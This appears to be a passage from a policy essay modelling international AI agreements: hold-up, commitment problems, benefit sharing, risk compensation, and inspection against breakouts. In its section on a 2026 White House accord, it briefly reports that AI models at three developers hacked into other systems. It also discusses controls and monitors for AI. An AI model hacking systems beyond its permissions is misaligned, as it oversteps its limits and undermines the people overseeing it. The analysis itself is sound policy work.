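If shares followed spending on safety instead, the same arithmetic would lead each country to spend 25 on safety. Negotiators would then need a measure of safety spending that is hard to inflate, and current public accounts are not good enough to provide one. Basing shares on population, or on capability at a past date, would be simpler. Using a past date works only if countries believe that the date will stay the same when they renegotiate.

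### The hold-up problem

Hold-up occurs when one party invests before a negotiation and the others use the negotiation to take part of the return. Suppose a country can spend 6 on making its data centres easy to inspect, which will save it 10 when it has to comply with an agreement. If the terms are already settled, it gains 4. If it invests before the talks, the other countries will know that it costs the country less to comply and will ask it for more. With equal bargaining power, they will take half of the saving, leaving the country with 5 after spending 6. It therefore does better to wait until the terms are settled before investing.

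Hold-up discourages published safety research more than safety work that protects only the country doing it. Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and each of two countries would get 30 if the talks failed. With equal bargaining power, they split the surplus of 40 and get 50 each. If one country protects only itself, raising its own no-deal payoff to 36, it gets 53. If it instead publishes safety research that raises both no-deal payoffs to 36, it still gets 50. The country therefore gains nothing by publishing research that the agreement would make redundant, although it would gain 6 without an agreement.

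The effect is larger when an investment also shifts power. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, models a ruling faction that can invest now to increase what there is to divide later. Whoever is in power later takes everything. Suppose the investment costs 10 and raises the later gains from 100 to 130. If the faction has an even chance of staying in power, investing raises its expected gains from 50 to 65, which more than covers the cost. If investing also lowers that chance to 40 per cent, its expected gains rise only to 52, and the increase of 2 doesn't cover the cost.

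An investment that costs 10 and raises the later gains only to 105 is wasteful. But if it also raises the faction's chance of staying in power to 60 per cent, the faction can expect 63 and will make the investment. For countries that expect to bargain over AI, safety measures that take time resemble the useful investment that weakens the investor, and rushing to increase capability resembles the wasteful one that strengthens it.

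### Investment before climate negotiations

Economists have studied this problem most closely in climate policy. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) models identical countries that invest in clean energy and then decide how much to emit. An agreement can bind them to emission limits but cannot specify how much they invest, because investment would be hard to verify.

To see the effect of timing in the one-period model, suppose three countries each want 20 units of energy. A country's cost is half the square of its energy shortfall, plus half the square of the three countries' total emissions, plus 2 for each unit of clean capacity it builds. The model then gives these results.

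| | Clean capacity per country | Energy used per country | Total emissions | Cost per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 14.7 | 16 | 4 | 45.3 |
| Limits agreed after countries invest | 13.3 | 14 | 2 | 46.7 |
| Limits agreed before countries invest | 17.8 | 18 | 0.7 | 37.8 |

The late agreement, negotiated after countries have invested, halves emissions but leaves every country worse off than no agreement. Countries end up with equal amounts of energy no matter who built the clean capacity, so a country that builds one more unit loses 0.7 units of its emissions allowance. Each country also expects the talks to reduce emissions, so it has less reason to prepare. With two countries instead of three, the late agreement leaves them exactly as well off as no agreement.

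The countries can't easily avoid this trap by refusing to negotiate. Once they have invested, they all gain from a deal, so a promise not to negotiate would not be believable. Harstad finds that late agreements are more likely to do harm if the technology is long-lasting or if other countries can copy it.

Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, allow for countries with different technologies and bargaining power. Two regions each choose a policy in the first period, such as a pollution standard, that affects how costly it will be to cut emissions in the second. They negotiate only in the second period. Three effects make their early policies too lax:

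- **Brinkmanship.** A region that is committed to polluting makes failed talks more painful for the other, which then concedes more. This effect is strongest for a region with a lot of bargaining power.
- **Substitution over time.** A region with little bargaining power will end up with little more than its no-deal payoff. It therefore prepares for failed talks, after which it would pollute more and have less use for early investment.
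- **Raising the rival's cost.** If each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that commits itself to polluting pushes the other to cut back.

Brinkmanship applies to AI most directly. In the example where failed talks leave each country with 30, suppose one country starts a reckless programme that would leave it with 20 and its rival with 10 if talks fail. The surplus from an agreement rises to 70, and the reckless country now gets 55 instead of 50. It gains by making failure worse for both countries, as long as its rival would lose more.

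Beccherle and Tirole find that delaying an agreement always leads to more pollution than reaching one at the start. If damage rises in proportion to emissions and clean investment replaces emissions one for one, brinkmanship and substitution cancel out the effect of expecting a deal, so early investment is the same as without talks and the talks still help. In other cases brinkmanship dominates, and late talks lead to more pollution than no talks. These results therefore support settling terms early more strongly than they support the claim that a late agreement is worse than none.

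The evidence for both models is thin. Harstad notes that Kyoto and Paris are the only two global climate agreements to learn from. He also cites a 2008 *New York Times* report in which countries seeking concessions complained that Denmark had a built-in advantage because it already used more renewable energy. This suggests that negotiators notice who has invested, but it doesn't show that anyone invested less as a result.

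### Where AI differs from climate

A country with clean energy can manage with a smaller emissions allowance, but safety research does not reduce a country's need for AI capability in the same way. If an agreement let countries build more powerful systems after showing they could control them, early safety work would improve a country's bargaining position. Hold-up is a bigger worry for safety measures that only make compliance easier.

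Under an agreement that limits training compute, a more efficient training method is the closest counterpart to a wind turbine, because it lets a country manage with less compute. Hold-up would discourage countries from developing such methods before the talks. That might be good for safety, because efficient methods also make a compute limit easier to get around.

The climate models also omit the main dangers of AI negotiations. Harstad assumes that countries are identical and keep to their emission limits. Climate change can't give one country a lead that lets it dictate terms to the rest, and its damage builds up over decades, which leaves time to correct a bad agreement. But a country that practises brinkmanship with AI might cause a catastrophe before talks begin.

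The policy advice drawn from these models is still useful. Beccherle and Tirole recommend that if countries can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty, they should at least limit the sale of permits for future emissions, because selling these permits commits them to polluting more later. For AI, a comparable first step would be a short agreement that new capability will not count towards anyone's share.

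### How long the terms should last

Hold-up returns whenever an agreement is about to expire. Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, finds that investment falls towards the end of a contract because countries are preparing for the next round of bargaining. Tighter limits near the end can offset this. Better still, the countries can keep a strict agreement in force as the default while they renegotiate it. A country that has neglected to invest will then find the default burdensome and have a weaker bargaining position.

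For AI, this would mean that strict safety terms stay in force if talks on a new agreement fail. A country that had invested in testing and control could accept those terms, while one that had not would have to make concessions to get them relaxed.

The end of an AI agreement could be more dangerous than the end of a climate agreement. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that if developers are confident a fixed-term agreement will lapse, they can use the remaining time to prepare for faster development afterward. The agreement would then have delayed development at first and sped it up later.

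Long terms also give countries more reason to bargain hard over their shares. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that when states care more about the future, they find agreements easier to enforce but also bargain harder and may delay signing. In the contest over shares, each country spends a quarter of whatever is at stake. Ignoring discounting, each therefore spends 25 if an agreement divides gains of 100 once, and 250 if it fixes the division for ten such years. A permanent agreement should therefore avoid tying shares to capability at signing, though doing so is less harmful in a short one.

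### Promises that fall due after a decisive lead

Benefit sharing usually requires the winner to share after it has won, when the loser may have no way to enforce the agreement. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings do not help, because a victim may not survive to punish the betrayal. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, the threat of renewed racing sustains restraint. That threat would fail for the same reason if the winner of one round could prevent any further rounds.

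Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising power can credibly promise. Suppose two countries have 100 to divide and a war would destroy 20 of it. The future AI leader has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 32 to it and 48 to its rival. If the leader's chance later rises to 90 per cent, it could get 72 by fighting and would refuse to accept less, so it cannot credibly promise to leave its rival more than 28. The rival can get 48 by fighting now, so to avoid war the leader has to hand over at least 20 before the balance of power shifts.

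| Leader's later chance of winning a war | Most it can credibly promise for later | Payment needed before the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52 | 0 |
| 75% | 40 | 8 |
| 90% | 28 | 20 |
| Certain, and at no cost | 0 | 48 |

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in what one side could take by force exceeds the surplus from avoiding a fight. Here the surplus is 20. At 60 per cent the shift is 16, so the countries can reach a deal without an early payment. At 90 per cent the shift is 40, so bargaining breaks down without one.

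This limit matters for safety because a country has reason to take care only if the loser's share is large enough. In the corner-cutting example, a share of about 34 per cent makes care worthwhile, but a leader that could later take 72 per cent by force can credibly promise only 28 per cent. Promising more does not help, because the leader could still take 72 per cent whatever it had signed. A country that expects its rival to break the promise has the same reason to neglect safety as it would without an agreement. It also has a reason to spend on sabotage or a preventive attack.

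*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to artificial superintelligence. It estimates that a country which develops such a system alone is more than 50 per cent likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and concludes that its rivals could have a rational reason to attack first. The conclusion depends largely on this probability, which is a personal judgement.

A winner might still keep its promise because its own courts and voters insist on it, or because it wants to keep trading. Finke argues that if signatories cannot halt one another's AI development, great powers would comply with an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. But a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with those without it, which Finke considers uncertain.

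The other main uncertainty is how suddenly power would shift. Powell describes a result by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that adds to military strength. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, they adjust the division gradually and never fight, but a sudden, large shift can cause a war. In his later chapter, Powell concedes that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus may seem implausible, since states can rearm to offset it. The best statistical evidence for his mechanism comes from American state legislatures, where losing a few seats can transfer control overnight, and he considers that evidence of limited relevance where institutions are weak. The commitment problem is manageable if AI capability spreads gradually, but severe if there is a rapid and decisive breakthrough, the scenario that worries governments most.

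### Early instalments

A leader can make its promise more believable by delivering part of what it promised while its rival can still respond. It might deliver an instalment before each increase in its computing power, so that the increases never go far beyond what its instalments have covered.

The leader cannot hand over gains it does not yet have. Powell notes that borrowing or outside assistance could relax this limit, and a government could also transfer shares in existing companies. Instalments suit an unequal race better than an even one. Two evenly matched countries do not know which will owe the money, so early payments between them would cancel out.

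Paying early also weakens the incentive to take care, because only the money still unpaid encourages it. The losing country in the previous section stopped gambling once it could expect about 19 per cent of the prize for coming second. Suppose the leader promises it 30, with 20 paid in advance and 10 later. The country keeps the 20 whether it takes care or gambles. Without counting that 20, care is worth 16.2 and gambling 20.4, so the country still gambles. If it thinks the last 10 has only an even chance of arriving, the gap widens, with care worth 12.6 and gambling 19.2.

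### Assets held by third parties

The leader could instead deposit money with a neutral country or an international bank, which would pay the rival if the leader broke its promise. The deposit must be worth at least as much to the leader as the payment it is tempted to withhold. If the leader will owe 34 and would certainly lose the deposit by refusing to pay, a deposit of 34 is just enough. If it has an even chance of recovering the money by force or pressure, the deposit must be 68.

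This arrangement avoids the weakness of early instalments, because the rival receives nothing until the danger has passed. The holder could also release the money only to a country that had met agreed safety terms. But the deposit has to be large compared with gains that nobody can yet measure, and the holder has to be out of the leader's reach, because a country with a decisive military lead could threaten the holder as easily as its rival.

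If the rival doubts that the deposit's holder is independent, it will give the deposit little weight and keep racing, and the leader will have tied up money it could have spent on safety. A modest deposit is probably most useful early in an agreement, when the parties are still testing each other and neither is strong enough to seize it.

### Power-sharing

Power-sharing goes beyond benefit sharing by deliberately changing the balance of power, for example by giving other countries the leader's most advanced models, military technology or a veto over how the leader uses its systems. This addresses the cause of the commitment problem, because a rival that remains strong can still demand what it was promised. In the example based on Powell's model, if power-sharing keeps the leader's later chance of winning at 60 per cent instead of 90, the amount the leader can credibly promise rises from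 28 to 52, and no early payment is necessary.

The leading country has to give up the dominance that may have been its main reason for racing. It may refuse even if both countries would be richer, just as Powell's faction rejects a profitable investment that weakens its hold on power. Sharing advanced models also narrows the lead that allows a careful leader to slow down, and it increases the number of countries whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe. Sharing defensive technology instead would avoid some of these problems. Better protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons, or nuclear forces that are harder to destroy, would make a country more difficult to coerce without giving it a more powerful AI system.

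Doubts about power-sharing could harm safety more than doubts about money. A leader that suspects its rival will use shared models to overtake it has reason to speed up before handing them over, and a rival that expects to receive outdated models has reason to keep its own programme at full pace. Sharing models in small steps reduces both fears, since neither party risks much on any one transfer, but it may take too long in a fast-moving race.

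### Shared ownership and control rights

Countries could own shares in one another's leading AI companies from the start. The owners would receive their part of the profits automatically, and the winning government would have to seize foreign property to stop the payments. That is a more visible breach than failing to make a promised payment, although a government with a decisive lead might not care. Ownership would also give each country a financial reason to want the others' systems to be safe.

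Control rights go further by letting other countries block dangerous decisions before power shifts. Finke describes proposals in which signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any signatory could then halt development by withholding its key, which would directly strengthen control by letting people outside the leading project stop it. The system would fail if a country could build a secret data centre without these locks or learn to bypass them.

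A country that doubts its control rights will probably keep a national project in reserve. Suppose the reserve project costs 10 and would be worth 40 if the shared arrangement collapsed. The country will pay for it if it thinks the chance of collapse is above 25 per cent. The project's money and engineers are then unavailable for shared safety work, and the project may itself become dangerous.

A country could also build part of its commitment into its AI systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building systems that would refuse to help their own country disempower others. The leading country could offer this guarantee only if it knew how to control its systems, could show rivals that the refusal was genuine, and could not simply retrain the systems later. Each condition requires research on control that hardly any government now has reason to fund on the scale needed.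 Even if rivals did not believe the guarantee, much of the research would still make the leading country's systems safer.

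## Safety improvements that are spent on speed

Safety research makes an AI system of a given capability less dangerous. It also makes a more capable system less dangerous to build, so a developer may respond by developing faster. This response, called offsetting, gives up part of the reduction in risk. An agreement that pays for safety research without limiting speed may therefore reduce risk by less than it would if developers did not speed up.

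### How offsetting works

Economists call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition with Robert Trager, describes it in two steps. A safety breakthrough first makes systems safer at every level of performance. Companies then choose a higher level of performance to outcompete their rivals, which can cancel out the whole safety improvement.

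Offsetting can occur without moral hazard. Even a country that would suffer all the harm from a catastrophe can respond to a safety improvement by developing AI faster, because the improvement has made the catastrophe less likely.

The essay *notes on risk compensation* works out the size of the effect for one developer with no rivals. Other people first do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then chooses a capability C. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer gets C + k if it avoids one and 0 if it doesn't, where k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is

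e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A little more capability raises the value of success at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k.

Suppose safety work doubles, from an S of 10 to an S of 20.

| Value of life without AI (k) | Capability chosen, before and after | Risk before | Risk after, if capability stays the same | Risk after the developer responds |
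|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15, then 25 | 78% | 53% | 71% |
| 0 | 10, then 20 | 63% | 39% | 63% |
| 5 | 5, then 15 | 39% | 22% | 53% |

If the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe (k = 0), it doubles capability, which cancels the whole safety improvement. If it thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe, it cancels only part of the improvement. In the more usual case, it thinks life without AI is better than a catastrophe, so it triples capability and the risk rises.

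The developer in the last row is acting in its own interest. Its expected payoff rises from 6.1 to 9.4 because, for it, the extra capability outweighs the extra risk. If a second country received the same gains but valued life without AI at 50, its expected payoff would fall from 33 to 31. Safety research can therefore benefit the country building AI while harming a country that has more to lose.

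### Limits on capability

These results assume that the developer can always gain from more capability. If capability cannot go above 15, the developer with a k of 5 still raises the risk from 39 to 53 per cent when safety work doubles. But it then cannot increase capability further, so more safety work reduces the risk. The risk returns to 39 per cent when safety work reaches three times its original level and falls to 22 per cent at six times.

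A limit on AI capability could be technical or financial, or an agreement could impose it. A treaty that caps capability would stop developers from using safety improvements to move faster, so the same research budget would provide more protection.

Research on drivers suggests that competition matters too. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously. Most safety measures that researchers have studied still seem to do some good, partly because people take time to adjust. But according to *notes on risk compensation*, the evidence for a large compensating effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where a little extra speed can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. Ordinary drivers gain much less from recklessness. A close AI race probably resembles NASCAR more than ordinary driving.

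Developers can also only offset a safety improvement by speeding up if safety concerns were slowing them down. A reader of the essay objected that AI developers are already going almost as fast as they can, so better safety gives them little reason to speed up. The author agreed that safety concerns do not yet slow developers much, but thought they might as systems became more dangerous. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies care little about safety, because they are already near the limit of what they can build.

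Developers' beliefs about safety matter as much as the improvement itself. If the developer with a k of 5 wrongly believes that safety work has doubled, it triples capability with no extra protection, and the risk rises from 39 to 78 per cent. An agreement that exaggerated the success of its research could therefore do more harm than an agreement that funded no research.

### Offsetting between rival countries

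Competition gives countries another reason to offset safety improvements by moving faster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes the basic trade-off, in which each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance has a large effect on who wins.

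In the corner-cutting example, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries are careful, 20 per cent if one cuts corners and 30 per cent if both do. If the countries agree to give the loser 40 per cent of the prize, being careful is worth 45 and cutting corners is worth 43, so both are careful. A safety breakthrough that reduces all three risks by the same proportion can undermine this agreement.

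| Reduction in each risk | Risk if both stay careful | What the countries do | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Both are careful | 10% |
| 25% | 7.5% | Both are careful | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5% | Both cut corners | 15% |
| 75% | 2.5% | Both cut corners | 7.5% |

In this example, a breakthrough that halves every risk makes catastrophe more likely. Cutting corners is now worth 48.6 and being careful 47.5, so both countries start cutting corners. The same happens with any breakthrough that removes between about 31 and 67 per cent of the risk. A smaller one doesn't change their behaviour, and a larger one removes more risk than cutting corners adds.

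Without any sharing, both countries would have cut corners all along, and the same breakthrough would have lowered the risk from 30 to 15 per cent, the same level as with the agreement. To keep both countries careful, the loser's share would have to rise from 34 per cent before the breakthrough to 43 per cent after it. A fixed share that is large enough when an agreement begins may therefore become too small because the safety research has succeeded.

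*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper, finds a similar pattern in a race that unfolds over time. Two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period, each can wait, deploy a limited version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, the enmity between them, which is between 0 and 1.

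In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the states hold back from using the most powerful versions of their AI if each attempt has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits, and the two use their most powerful versions only if they draw level. Below about 17 per cent, both always use them. Research that cuts the chance from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 per cent therefore makes the race more likely to end in disaster. Once both states always use their most powerful versions, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

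Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk when enmity is high, because hostile states are already taking the greatest risks available. However, higher enmity itself either raises the overall risk in their model or leaves it unchanged.

Researchers disagree about how often offsetting would outweigh the whole improvement. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because in its model this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular rule decides who wins. *notes on risk compensation* takes the possibility more seriously but expects offsetting to be partial in most cases. The examples above show sudden jumps partly because they give countries only a few choices. A country that could adjust its speed gradually would probably lose some of the improvement without ending up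 in greater danger.

### Estimates for three racing firms

Gan's model of three racing firms allows gradual adjustment. Gan raises either the share of computing power that every firm must devote to safety, normally 5 per cent, or the safety yield, which is the amount of knowledge each month of safety research produces.

| Change | Computing power spent on capability | Risk at unchanged speed | Risk once firms adjust |
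|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Safety share of 10% | 59% | about 65% | 67.5% |
| Safety share of 25% | 75% | about 46% | 53.6% |
| Safety yield 25% higher | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| Safety yield 50% higher | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| Safety yield doubled | 95% | 32% | 44% |

The two approximate figures follow from Gan's formulas. The others are Gan's own results.

Risk falls in every case, even though the firms offset between about a quarter and a third of each safety improvement by speeding up. In this model, offsetting makes safety spending less effective but doesn't justify avoiding it.

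The firms speed up because more productive safety research leaves less danger at the old speed. Another month of delay then removes slightly less danger, but the firms still require the same reduction to accept it. Less productive research can also speed up the race. If its yield falls by a quarter, delay no longer reduces the risk enough for firms to accept it, so they put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability and the risk rises to 89 per cent.

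Real firms may speed up less than the firms in the model. With a safety share of 25 per cent, the modelled firms put all their remaining computing power into capability and leave none for customers. They can do this because the model gives them no income from customers before the race ends. Real firms need that income, so they would probably have less computing power to divert. However, the modelled firms might have offset more without the 75 per cent limit.

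Limiting speed reduces risk far more than spending more on safety does. Gan's common rule would bring the risk down to about 6 per cent with the safety share still at 5 per cent. Raising that share to 25 per cent as well would bring the risk down to about 4 per cent.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House accord shows what safety commitments without a speed limit look like. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google. It is a domestic agreement with companies, not a treaty. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy leading models should have four layers of protection:

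- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls should also prevent models from hacking into other systems. Three of the signatories had recently reported such hacking by their own models. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

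In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race but could still make it safer. If audits led every firm to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 if the firms did not also speed up. However, the accord does not require so large an increase, and Gan's model does not measure how well audits work.

Audits could also slow development in a way that Gan's model leaves out. An auditor might find that an AI system is more dangerous than its developer thought, and the developer might then delay it. In the one-developer example, if the developer wrongly believed that its safety work had doubled, correcting that belief would cut the risk from 78 to 39 per cent. An audit that could block a release would act as a speed limit, but the accord has no penalties for a company that ignores its auditor.

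The accord would do little to reassure other countries. It does not require companies to publish audit results, so a foreign government could not tell whether American firms were becoming safer or only faster. An international version would need to give other governments some access to the results, and companies could still offset safety improvements by moving faster unless it also limited speed.

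### Safety research that rivals can share

Sharing safety research can directly speed up a race if the findings also make AI more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of cooperating with a rival on safety research. The work might advance AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

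They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure and model evaluation methods. This is an expert judgement about risks, not a measurement, and they did not compare the benefits.

Some safety research and evaluation methods also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable and therefore more useful. Evaluators may tell a model to "think step by step" to find out the best it can do, and this instruction also improves its performance on many tasks. Similarly, a shared computing cluster could run safety experiments or train more powerful models.

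Other findings mainly improve safety. A method for proving how much computing power a developer used in training probably does nothing to make the model more capable, and neither does a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that rivals could jointly test the systems that monitor and supervise AI models without the same risks as jointly testing the models themselves. Such tests would directly support AI control and might do little to help a rival catch up.

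Nuclear weapons provide a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on Jeffrey Ding's research on transfers of nuclear safety technology, say this was possible because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

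AI safety methods will often fail the second condition. A method for making a model behave as intended may be part of how developers train it, so explaining the method could reveal how the model is trained. Methods that work from outside the model, such as monitoring its actions or securing the computers it runs on, are more like a lock that is separate from the warhead it protects.

Even a purely protective finding can lead governments to take offsetting risks. A government with better locks on its warheads might feel safe giving more warheads to commanders in the field. A country with better monitoring might deploy an AI system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Avoiding research that adds capability therefore removes only one of the ways sharing can speed up a race.

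*notes on risk compensation* suggests favouring research that does more to reduce the risks of systems developers already plan to deploy than those of the more dangerous systems they are holding back. In the corner-cutting example, suppose a breakthrough halves the risk when both countries are careful but does not reduce it when a country cuts corners. Being careful becomes more attractive, so if the rival is careful, the share the loser must receive to prevent corner-cutting falls from 34 to 27 per cent. If the breakthrough halved every risk, the share would have to rise to 43 per cent.

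The drawback is that developers may eventually build the more capable systems anyway, and those systems most need safety research. An agreement could fund that research while limiting the systems' deployment until the research succeeds. That would be safer than neglecting the research or publishing it with no limit on deployment.

### A follower that learns from the leader

If a less careful country could cause a global catastrophe, the country leading in AI has a strong reason to share what it knows about safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this could help. In its scenario, the follower is six months behind, develops at full speed and produces safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. Both countries continue until their AI surpasses human scientists in every field, and either can cause a catastrophe along the way. Gan compares three possibilities for the follower's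 safety knowledge.

| What the leader does | Follower learns at half the leader's rate | Follower learns at the leader's full-speed rate | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and spends 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

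The figures are the risk of a global catastrophe. Sharing knowledge barely helps if the leader races, because little safety knowledge exists to share before both countries reach dangerous levels of capability. It helps far more if the leader slows down and invests in safety. With the limits in the last row, sharing cuts the risk from 90 to 35 per cent. The limits also help more when countries share knowledge, since without sharing they cut the risk only from 99 to 90 per cent.

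These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that both countries remain dangerous until they finish. If the first country to finish could end the danger from the other, a 12-month pause by the leader would leave a global risk of 29 per cent, with only 10 percentage points coming from the follower. Sharing safety knowledge could then remove at most those 10 points. The estimates also assume a 75 per cent risk at full speed, as Gan's model of racing firms does, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting the actual danger.

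They also leave out offsetting, because Gan fixes each country's development plan in advance, so neither speeds up when the follower becomes safer. If the two countries lost between a quarter and a third of the improvement by speeding up, as the racing firms do, sharing under the limits in the last row would cut the risk from 90 to roughly 50 per cent instead of 35. This estimate is rough, because the follower is already moving at full speed and may be less able to offset the improvement. The leader has more room to speed up, and might end its pause early once it feared the follower's mistakes less.

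Sharing could also make the leader more patient. In the example from Tan's model, a leader that thought its system was five percentage points safer than its rival's had a launch threshold of 6.25 instead of 12.5. If shared research made the rival's system equally safe, and the leader believed it, the threshold would return to 12.5. The leader could no longer justify a rushed launch by arguing that its rival would be more careless.

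## Verification and agreed safety research

If countries ignore a limit on how fast they develop AI, they can still offset safety improvements by developing it faster, so each will want proof that the others comply. Inspection can provide that proof and make cheating not worth the risk. But it is expensive, and countries will pay for it only while the agreement is worth more to them than a race. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much inspection an agreement needs and how much the parties would be willing to fund.

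### How much inspection deters a breakout

In Gan's game, two countries, a leader and a follower, agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. Either can then attempt a breakout, secretly advancing its AI despite the agreement.

| Outcome for a country | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other never answers | 20% | 3.2 |
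| Both advance | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.6 |

These payoffs follow from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one country's breakout goes unanswered, in which case it gets all 4. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

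Without inspection this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance and each gets 1.0. With inspection, if inspectors discover a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the other country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from waiting.

A country tempted to break out is therefore comparing a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. The gamble stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches

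(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32 per cent.

Inspectors can miss two breakouts in three and still deter them. How hard they must look depends on the response window, the time a country has to detect a breakout and answer it before the lead becomes decisive. If inspectors would make m findings a month on average during a breakout, they catch it within a window of w months with probability

1 − e^(−mw).

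A 32 per cent chance requires mw to be 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 per month. At that minimum rate, inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a breakout.

Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on inspection. Gan sets each country's cost at 27m, where m is the level of inspection, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum inspection needed for deterrence costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64. This is still better than a race, but inspection takes more than half of the gain from cooperating.

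Deterring breakouts costs much less than preventing them. At the minimum level of inspection, a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. The agreement therefore depends on governments judging the odds correctly. A government that thought it had only a 20 per cent chance of getting caught would expect a payoff of 2.76 from a breakout and would try it. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so an agreement with enough inspection can still fail if each country expects the other to cheat.

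The figure of 27 is illustrative and covers only the resources used for inspection. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. If they are right, governments would accept less inspection than the model allows.

### Why the response window shrinks

The countries keep installing computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months in Gan's scenario. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and needs less time to catch up with the leader's frozen systems. The leader still appears just as far ahead, because neither country's AI improves during the pause.

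| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0. The most inspection the countries will pay for is just enough to deter a breakout when the window is 6.9 months (0.383/0.0556). The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but their work would cost more than the agreement is worth.

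In Gan's model of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents cooperation from the start. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

The agreement is also more fragile when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer of these ideas are left to spread as the follower catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. A follower with equal computing power that relied only on its own research would close the same gap in 4.4 months. An agreement with that follower could never start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost. Sharing computing power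 as a benefit of the agreement would therefore have a hidden drawback, because it would give the leader less time to respond.

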